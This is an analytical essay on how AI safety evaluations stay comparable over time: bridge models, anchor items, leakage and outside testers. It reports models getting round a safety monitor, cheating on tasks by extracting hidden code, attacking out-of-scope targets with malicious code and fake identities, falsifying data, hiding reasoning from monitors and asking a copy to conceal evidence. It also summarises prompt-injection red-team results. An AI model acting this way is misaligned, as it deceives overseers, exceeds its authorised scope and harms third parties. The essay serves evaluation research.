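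A developer who does a bridge run with only one model can't estimate the slope and has to assume it. Even Costa's comparisons could reliably detect a slope other than 1 only if it differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models. Choosing bridge models with widely spread scores would reduce that number.

A formula fitted to some models can also fail for others outside their range. For example, OpenAI adjusts scores on HealthBench, its medical test, for answer length, but notes that its models' default answers had become shorter than those it used to calibrate the penalty. GPT-6 Sol's answers on the main version averaged 977 characters, and the formula still added 6.1 points to its score.

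### Questions that stay in the test

Exam designers can't ask last year's pupils to sit this year's paper, so they carry over some of the questions. The OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices* explains how this works in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. Of the 234 mathematics questions in the 2022 test, 74 were anchor items, which are questions reused from earlier tests to link the new test to the old ones.

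PISA uses a statistical model called item response theory. In a common version, each pupil has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* × (*θ* − *b*)

Analysts fix *a* and *b* for the anchor items at their earlier values, then estimate the new questions' values from the pupils' answers. This puts every pupil's ability on the old scale, whichever questions the pupil saw. If an anchor item no longer fits its old values, perhaps because schools have started teaching that topic, analysts can let its values change.

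Anchor items rarely all show the same improvement among pupils, so the choice of items affects the result. PISA expresses this extra uncertainty as a link error. Robitzsch and Lüdtke note in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA* that the uncertainty of a trend includes link error and the error from sampling pupils. Testing more pupils reduces only the sampling error.

PISA has also changed its testing conditions and scoring. From 2015 it tested most pupils on computers, and it stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. The OECD widened the margins of error on comparisons with past results instead of recalculating those results. OpenAI does the opposite when it recalculates older models' scores and prints them without margins of error. Recalculating can give a better comparison, but PISA's method leaves the published record intact and shows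 readers how much less certain the trend has become.

Researchers have adapted these methods to AI by using whole benchmarks as anchors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale using only models' average scores, because results for individual questions often aren't available. It warns that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A developer could exploit this by splitting a test on which its model did well.

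Some AI benchmarks also quickly stop being useful as anchors because models saturate them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports that HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning from 2019, lasted until 2023. A set of practice problems for a US mathematics contest, released in December 2024, lasted until 2026. Other anchors, including MMLU, did not saturate during the period the paper covers.

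### Errors along a chain

A developer that replaces its test several times needs several links, and their errors accumulate. The table continues the jailbreak example, assuming that each further link is as precise as the first. It shows how far the estimated odds of failure could be off, first from chance and then from a small bias of 0.1 in log-odds that always runs in the same direction:

| Links | Chance (95% margin) | Constant bias |
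|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.1 |
| 4 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.4 | Factor of 2.7 |

Random errors in the links partly cancel, but a constant bias adds up, so after ten links the bias matters more. A developer could introduce such a bias by building every new test from its latest model's failures.

The general index of AI ability from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, shows how much a change in measurement can shift scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the firm recalculated the index on a new basis at least five times without changing its name. Each time, the median model's score fell to between 56% and 88% of its previous value. Even if a model's score had fallen only to 88% each time, an unchanged model that began at 60 would have ended at about 32 after five changes.

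The paper therefore used item response theory to put all the models on one scale. It could link distant periods because some models had taken tests from several periods. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, had results on 17 tests spanning 2024 to 2026. The method assumes that a model stays the same, so the paper treated updated models as separate versions even when a company sold them under one name.

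A developer can shorten its chain in the same way, by keeping a frozen copy of an early model and running it on every new test, so that one direct comparison replaces several links. Eventually the old model will fail almost everything, and its score will no longer be informative. GPT-5.6 Sol is already close to that point on OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts for high-risk biology, where it refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The developer should add a newer frozen model before the old one reaches the bottom of the scale.

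### OpenAI's rerun of its alignment tests

OpenAI slightly updated five alignment tests, including the Auto-review test, and ran them again on 22 September 2026, after releasing GPT-6 Astra. It tested both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new versions. It left the launch results in the main text and put the new ones in an appendix, so readers can see both.

In two of the tests, a model may try to get round a refusal from Auto-review, the safety monitor for coding agents, or attack a forbidden shortcut planted in the system around a hacking task:

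| Failure | Sol at launch | Sol, updated test | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Astra, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round Auto-review | 5% | 7.3% | +2.3 | +0.40 | 0% |
| Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 59.6% | +4.2 | +0.17 | 0% |

The shortcut test changed more in percentage points, but the Auto-review test changed more in log-odds because its failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%, a much larger proportional increase.

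OpenAI doesn't say what it changed in the tests, and both rises could be due to chance. The Auto-review rates quoted in the card are all consistent with 300 runs per model. If each model did have 300 runs, the margin of error on the 2.3-point rise is nearly 4 points, and it would be about 8 points for a shortcut test of the same size. OpenAI may also have changed its definition of an attack on the shortcut, since it counted a "substantial attack" at launch, while the appendix counts attempts to exploit the shortcut.

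Astra can't serve as a bridge model, linking scores from the two versions of the test, because its measured failure rates were zero. A model that never failed in 300 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, and it might also record no failures on a test twice as hard. Converting the rates to log-odds doesn't help, because log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. Sol failed often enough to show a change in the test, and OpenAI's next revision will also need a bridge model that still fails sometimes.

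The main conclusion doesn't depend on the update, because Sol failed and Astra didn't on both versions. The results are harder to reconcile for a third test, which measures whether a model admits that its search tool isn't working. At launch, OpenAI said that Sol failed 10 times as often as Astra. A week after the update, in an appendix on its always-on agents, it gave failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 49. Astra's rate would have fallen from about 8% if Sol's hadn't changed, and Sol's would have risen from about 16% if Astra's hadn't changed. OpenAI doesn't say which version of the test produced the later figures or comment on the difference.

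### Why a growing test set isn't enough

Developers could avoid some of this work by using a monotonic metric, one where changes to the measurement can worsen the result or leave it unchanged but can't improve it. One way to build such a metric seems to be to let the developer add test items but never remove any.

Even with this rule, a developer can raise the score without changing the model by adding easy items. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 items, and the developer adds 100 easy items, all of which the model passes. The score rises from 80% to 90% (180 out of 200).

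Here is that model over three years, with harder items in the third. The last three columns show possible repairs:

| Items added | Passed | Score on all items | Each year's score | Worst year's score | Known failures that still reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: 100 ordinary | 80 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20 |
| Year 2: 100 easy | 100 | 90% | 80%, 100% | 80% | 20 |
| Year 3: 100 hard | 70 | 83.3% | 80%, 100%, 70% | 70% | 50 |

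**Separate scores for each year** prevent easy new items from hiding the old result, and each year's set forms its own series. A developer could still headline a 100% score on the new items, so this format is monotonic only for readers who look at every row. The samples are also small. A score of 80% on 100 items has a margin of error of about 8 points, and after ten years readers would have ten such scores to follow.

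**The worst score across versions** can only fall or stay the same when a developer adds a test set. The developer could still raise it by merging sets, since the first two years score 90% together but have a worst score of 80% when kept separate. It would therefore have to fix the boundaries between sets in advance. It could also train the model specifically on its weakest set, or stop writing hard ones.

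The worst score also exaggerates bad luck. If a model's true score were 90% on each of ten sets of 100 items, its worst measured score would average about 85%. A developer that added more sets would tend to report a lower worst score, even for an equally safe model. To compare two models fairly, the developer would have to run both on the same sets.

OpenAI uses a similar rule within its multi-turn jailbreak test. For a given number of attacks, the model succeeds only if it resists them all, so further attacks can't raise its score. But in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI expects results to vary more when there are many attacks, partly because the grader also has to be right every time. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would fail about 40% of scenarios with 50 attacks.

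A developer can keep a list of confirmed failures, try each one on every new model and publish how many still occur. Adding easy items doesn't lower this count, whereas it would lower a failure rate by increasing the denominator. OpenAI does something close to this when it checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing, and when it reports how often a model repeats errors that users had flagged.

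The developer can easily improve this count without making the model much safer by training it against the listed prompts, while slight variations still work. It can also test each failure too few times. If a failure occurs in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and ten attempts will miss it 35% of the time. The main drawback is that searching harder makes the developer look worse. Publishing the count together with how much the developer searched would help, as would letting outsiders add failures they find.

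All three repairs address little besides added items. These numbers can all still improve if the developer switches to a more lenient grader. A strictly one-way rule would also keep mistakes in the record. If five of the 20 original failures turned out to be translations that the company's policy allows, the count ought to fall to 15. The developer should be able to withdraw faulty items, provided it gives the reason and publishes the count with and without them.

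Separate yearly scores are the best default of the three because readers can calculate the worst score from them, but not the reverse. The failure count is a useful addition for severe harms, where even one working jailbreak matters.

### When old items leak

The strongest objection to all these designs is that they rely on old test items, which can stop being a valid measure. Once the items or their solutions are public, a later model may learn them in training, which raises its score without any change to the test.

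ExploitBench, the hacking test that OpenAI rebuilt with newly disclosed flaws, provides recent evidence of this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the original test and 31.5% on the newer version, while GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, fell from 43.4% to zero. As with GPT-6 Sol's drop, the cause could be leakage, harder flaws or both.

A bridge run can help separate the two explanations if an old enough model is available. Suppose a model that finished training before any of the flaws became public scores 40% on the older set and 25% on the newer one. Leakage can't explain that 15-point gap, so the newer set is probably harder. If a recent model scores 90% and 45%, its gap is 30 points larger, and difficulty alone is unlikely to account for the increase. The recent model's gap is also larger in log-odds, at 2.40 compared with 0.69 for the old model.

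Developers can also train for a test without seeing its items. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that METR's published descriptions of its tasks would let developers train on similar ones. It adds that solving even one more task could keep a model on the expected trend, because METR fits a curve to the results. The post shows that the time-horizon test is vulnerable, but it does not show that any company has exploited this.

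A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed this awareness in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says that tests in which models reason about how they will be graded or monitored can be treated much like contaminated ones. Keeping test items secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

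### Hidden items, rotation and overlap

Hidden items are the most direct protection against leaks. OpenAI's virology test, for example, uses 350 unpublished questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But readers can't check the quality of hidden items, and a developer that has them can still train on similar ones. Each time its staff study the failures and adjust the model, the test becomes slightly less independent of training. Hidden items are therefore more convincing when someone other than the developer holds them.

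Rotation limits how long any item is exposed. If a developer replaces a quarter of its items each year, every item lasts four years, and three quarters of each test can serve as anchors for the next. Rotation can also reveal leaks. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 12 points on the carried-over items but by only 4 on the new ones, which both models take for the first time. The difference suggests that the new model has learned something specific to the old items. But the developer has to keep writing good questions, and the anchors are always the items most likely to have leaked.

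During an overlap period, the developer runs both the old and new tests for a release or two before retiring the old one. A company that releases three models in each generation, as OpenAI did over nineteen days with the GPT-6 family, would have six bridge models after two generations. Six is far below the 23 to 31 that Costa recommends for detecting small departures, but six models would reveal large ones, which a single bridge model can't do. Overlap adds running costs but needs no extra questions, so it should be the minimum whenever a developer replaces a test.

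A frozen test is still useful after its items leak. A pass on an old item is weak evidence of safety, because the model may have learned that item, but a failure still indicates a problem, perhaps a more serious one if the model has already seen the right response. A developer can therefore keep its frozen items to catch models that get worse, and use fresh ones to support any claim that a model has become safer.

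## Tests and evidence that the developer does not control

Besides hidden test items, an outsider can have control of the grader, access to the model, or records of what the model does after release. Any of these can be an external anchor, meaning a measurement, test set or reference point that the developer doesn't control. Outsiders rarely hold all four, so the developer usually keeps some influence:

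| What the outsider holds | Example | What the developer can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacks | Which model version takes the test, and whether anyone sees the score |
| Grader | METR's rule on cheating | Which findings METR may publish |
| Access to the model | Tests by government institutes | How long access lasts, and what testers can see |
| Outcome data | Reports of incidents | Which internal incidents outsiders hear about |

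### Attacks from Gray Swan

The security firm Gray Swan tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection. OpenAI published Gray Swan's results for GPT-6 Astra alongside those from its own automated attacks:

| Successful attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3.2-fold |

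(OpenAI gives the first row as resistance rising from 96.23% to 99.79%, apparently from Sol to Astra.)

The tests all show that Astra is more resistant, but the size of the improvement differs between them. The different denominators explain little of this difference. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold reduction. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also uses in its internal test. Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder, but they are better evidence of how Astra handles attacks that OpenAI didn't design.

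Anthropic's results show a smaller disagreement between tests. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser test of 129 scenarios. In Gray Swan's broader test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both tests suggest that the model is very resistant, but someone who saw only the browser result might think the problem was solved.

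Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% cannot be fairly compared unless both models faced the same attacks. Both figures come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts, but OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, while TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes Anthropic's version as having 1,130.

TechFeed also reports that Anthropic developed this benchmark jointly with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark. Retiring that test was reasonable, but a developer that helps design the replacement has some control over it, even if it never sees the attacks.

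### Who decides what counts as a success

When METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time), the result depended almost entirely on one grading rule, because Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
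|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR published all three and called none of them a robust measurement. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the lowest figure is the most reassuring. A developer grading the same runs could have published only that figure, 11.3 hours, and truthfully said it came from the standard method.

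An outside grader can also make errors that its owner wouldn't notice when testing its own models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI staff then read many of the failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap.

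One prompt was a question about how a landlord could hide discrimination against families, old people and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen all applicants by the same lawful criteria. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude, which more often redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing.

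The scoring rule magnified these errors because it counted only the most harmful tenth of responses. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of a perfectly safe model's responses as completely harmful. Those responses make up a fifth of the worst tenth, so the model's score falls from 1 to 0.8.

OpenAI's check covered only failures, so it couldn't find unsafe Claude responses that had passed. But the correction favoured a competitor, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected score, so readers can't see how much of the gap remained.

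The choice of test items probably favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI's staff had found many of the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and had built almost all of the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. A test made from one model's failures gives other models an advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes it difficult to compare the companies' models directly.

In the exchange, each company also applied its own choice of denominator to the other's models. On factual questions without web access, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70%, while OpenAI's models nearly always answered in one of the two tests. In that test, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Claude therefore looks safer than o3 if wrong answers are measured as a share of all questions, but about equal if they are measured as a share of the questions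 each model answered.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to support misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's argument that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests, and the exchange supports it. The grader errors suggest that the company being tested should also see its failures and be able to dispute them, with both the original and corrected scores made public.

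### Testing before and after release

Government institutes can test models before release if developers let them. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. They had what NIST, the US standards agency, calls a limited period of access, and they shared their findings with OpenAI.

An institute that gives several companies' models the same tasks can also make comparisons that aren't possible from system cards. The Decoder reports that on expert hacking tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. The difference between them was within the margin of error, but both scored well above GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

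AISI found misbehaviour in Astra that did not appear in OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour. OpenAI had planted a forbidden shortcut in a test of very hard hacking problems, and Astra never attacked it. AISI also simulated hard hacking problems, but made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the task and attacked targets on the simulated internet. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs.

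Both results can be right, because the two tests involved different temptations. Astra also often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. OpenAI gives no figure for Sol on AISI's test, so AISI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol. But it shows that a score of zero on OpenAI's test was a poor basis for expecting Astra to stay within an unstated limit.

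Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo said low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the test was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

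Kaur calculates how much a clean result can prove. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's harm rate is *p*₁ or some lower rate *p*₀. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% are multiplied by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77, which is almost no evidence. One harmful response among the 520 would multiply the odds of the higher of these two rates by 1.54. A small outside test can therefore rule out common failures, but for rare ones it is more useful for finding a failure than for showing that there are none.

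Testers with only a few days can learn more from a skilled attack than from a fixed list of prompts. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Testers learn nothing about whether a model is safe from an attack that succeeds equally often against both.

After release, anyone with an account can test a model, but some of the answers may come from a different model. Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests for Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, which included those answers in a blended score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The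 blended score reflects what customers receive, but neither scoring method measures Fable 5's own ability on the questions it didn't answer. With hardware attestation, testers could at least verify which model had answered.

### Predicting real use from public conversations

Outsiders can't normally see how often a model misbehaves in real use, because users' conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations can be used to predict how often models misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could compare the predictions with private data.

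They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. The study had four steps:

1. Take a random sample of about 100,000 conversations.
2. Replace the final reply in each with a new one from the model under test. The models were OpenAI's o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.
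3. Have a grader based on GPT-5 Thinking check the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour.
4. Compare the rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. This is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were two to three years old and the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. Tests with WildChat even revealed that GPT-5.1 was using its search tool as a calculator, at a rate similar to the real one.

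A threefold error is still too large for checking most claims of progress. If WildChat gives a failure rate of 30 per 100,000, an error of that size would put the real rate at 10 or 90. A developer could halve its failure rate, and the change would be smaller than the error. Comparing two models on the same conversations may work better, because some errors will affect both alike. The resulting rankings are useful but far from reliable. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and real rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

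In six categories connected with agents, such as false claims to have finished a task, the method's average error was about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large errors probably account for most of that difference. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

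An outsider could download WildChat, collect replies from any model on sale and grade them. When the grader couldn't read the model's private reasoning, the average prediction error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for predictions about concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Outsiders couldn't check the real rates, so they have to trust OpenAI's account of how accurate the predictions were. The study applied ChatGPT's safeguards in both of its measurements, but outsiders couldn't be sure that a model reached through the API had the same ones. WildChat is also public, so a developer could train on it, and the predictions might then no longer hold.

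Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, an automated testing tool developed by Anthropic, and the two agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 Thinking with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

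### What incident reports add

Incidents can expose dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI built its test with the planted shortcut after the security incident involving Hugging Face, and AISI based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. A developer can't erase an incident by changing a grader, and a victim outside the company can report it.

Incident counts are much less useful as a safety score because they depend on how much people use a model and how many incidents anyone detects. Suppose two models each cause 100 incidents. If monitors catch 80 of the first model's and 40 of the second's, the second model will look twice as safe.

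OpenAI's comparison of two models, Astra and Sol, shows why evidence from outside the developer matters. In simulated coding work on 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra could have misbehaved just as often. That would be a large drop in detection, but a smaller one could still explain part of the difference.

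METR drew a similar conclusion from incidents OpenAI shared with it, including Sol's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It found the reports reassuring because OpenAI had detected and disclosed the incidents. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it.

It may therefore be better to assess how a company handles incidents than to count them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, includes an indicator for reporting serious incidents and a new one for how companies respond to major harms. This avoids penalising a company for reporting more. But the experts choose their own weights, and they rely partly on what companies publish or tell them in a survey.

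### Outside measures change too

METR corrected its time horizons on 3 March 2026, after finding a mistake in its statistical model. For each AI model, METR fits a curve to the results on about 230 tasks:

log-odds of success = *β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's fitting procedure had wrongly penalized large values of *β*, which made the curves too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long.

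In a post on 20 March, METR (2026) explained that the correction had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had affected earlier models less. The correction therefore also reduced the apparent rate of progress. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, had been in the published results for eleven days when METR made the correction.

The change log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has one line about a "regularization mistake" and does not give its size. A later post gave the formula and compared old and new results for every model. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so others can repeat the calculation. OpenAI's log entry for its misconfigured HealthBench runs was about as brief but had no comparable accompanying explanation.

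Some choices that METR didn't change affect its results more than the mistake did. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap is mostly due to how much a few tasks can affect the result. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. An outside evaluator faces many of the same choices as a developer, but METR doesn't sell models.

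The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators and added two, and OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C. Also grading the companies on only the 35 shared indicators would show whether the two new ones contributed to the fall.

### Who approves, who pays and who gets quoted

METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had noted that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval.

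Testers may also depend on developers for evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its GPT-5 results. When cheating made Sol's time horizon unreliable, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of others. It was sensible to use these scores, but they made METR's conclusion less independent than its test.

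Commercial testers also depend on developers for money, and one that publishes embarrassing results may lose a customer even if nobody asks it to soften them. OpenAI describes its work with Gray Swan as a collaboration without saying who paid. Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they still need access before release, which a developer can shorten or refuse. Audits required by law could reduce testers' dependence on developers.

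Developers also choose which outside results to feature in their summaries, which are all that many people read. Anthropic mentioned Gray Swan's test in the summary of its card for Mythos 5, when that model had the best result yet, and did so again for Mythos 5.1, its most resistant model at that point. OpenAI's overview of Astra says the model is better at staying within its authorised scope, but leaves AISI's 60 out-of-scope runs for a later section. OpenAI didn't hide AISI's findings, since that section reports them in detail, along with Apollo's doubts about its own test.

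Some developers publish few or no outside results. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's only prompt-injection test for GPT-5.5 was internal and had a single score, and that Google had published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

A developer could address much of this by publishing, before testing begins, a list of the outside tests it has arranged. The list would give the tester, the model version, the length of access and the funder for each test. Each contract would let the tester publish on a fixed date, after a review limited to confidential or dangerous details, and the tester would mark any passage removed. The developer could then print each tester's own short summary at the front of the system card, including unfavorable ones.
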